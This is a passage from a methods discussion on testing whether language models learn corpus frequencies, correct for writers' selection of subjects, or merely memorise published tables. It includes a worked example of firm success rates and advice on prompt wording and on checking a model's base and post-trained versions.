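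A model may also fail to learn the corpus frequency. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) compared models with one billion and 13 billion parameters, using the larger model's predictions as an estimate of the true distribution. Among contexts about equally common in training, the smaller model did worse on those with more possible continuations. Testing a model on quantities that are the same in the corpus and the population would reveal this kind of error. If the model is off by ten points on those, a ten-point discrepancy elsewhere is little reason to think it has reproduced the effect of selection or corrected for it.

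The researcher should test the base model and each later version with the same prompt, because post-training can move an answer towards the population rate by accident. Suppose that 20% of firms succeed in each of three industries, but writers favour successes to a different degree in each. If post-training makes a model divide all the odds of success it learned from the corpus by ten, the model will report 20% only for an industry where the writers' selection had multiplied those odds by ten.

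| Recording ratio | True rate | Corpus rate | Pessimistic model | Model that corrects for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 71.4% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 20% | 92.6% | 55.6% | 20% |

The pessimistic model's answers still rise with the recording ratio across the three industries, although it looks perfect in the middle industry alone. The researcher can add a constant for pessimism or optimism, the same for every industry, to the formula at the start of this section and estimate c from how the answers change with r. The pessimistic model then has c = 1, which shows that it has not corrected for coverage at all. The same method would help with occupations, where post-training may raise the share of women a model reports in every occupation.

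**Memorised tables.** A model can also give the right answer because the answer was in its training data. Plečko and colleagues found that models did best on arrests, the census, university degrees and occupations. For three of these four subjects, the statistics they asked about are available online in the same form. The researchers tested for memorisation by checking whether models did better on questions whose wording the models could predict more easily, and found no relation. But a model could have learned a table of arrests without seeing the question, so this is weak evidence against memorisation.

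If the corpus is open, the researcher can search it for the table. Otherwise, it is better to ask the model about combinations of characteristics whose rates nobody has published, and to calculate the correct rates from the individual survey records. A model that reproduces the published rates but fails on these combinations has probably memorised the published rates, although the combinations may also be harder to estimate from any source.

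Each question needs several wordings. In *Cross-Care*, the group a model associated with a disease depended on the language of the prompt. The Llama and Mistral models, for example, tended to associate diseases with women when prompted in Chinese and with men when prompted in French. The researcher should choose the wordings in advance and report how much the answers vary, instead of keeping only the wording whose answers best match the population statistics.

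The wording should also specify the population. A useful check is to ask for both the share of all funded firms that succeed and the share of funded firms in news articles that succeed. A model that distinguishes all funded firms from those in the news should answer about 20% and 71.4%, respectively. If it answers 71.4% both times, it is probably treating the articles as a fair sample. If it answers 20% both times, it may have learned a published success rate but nothing about how writers choose their subjects.
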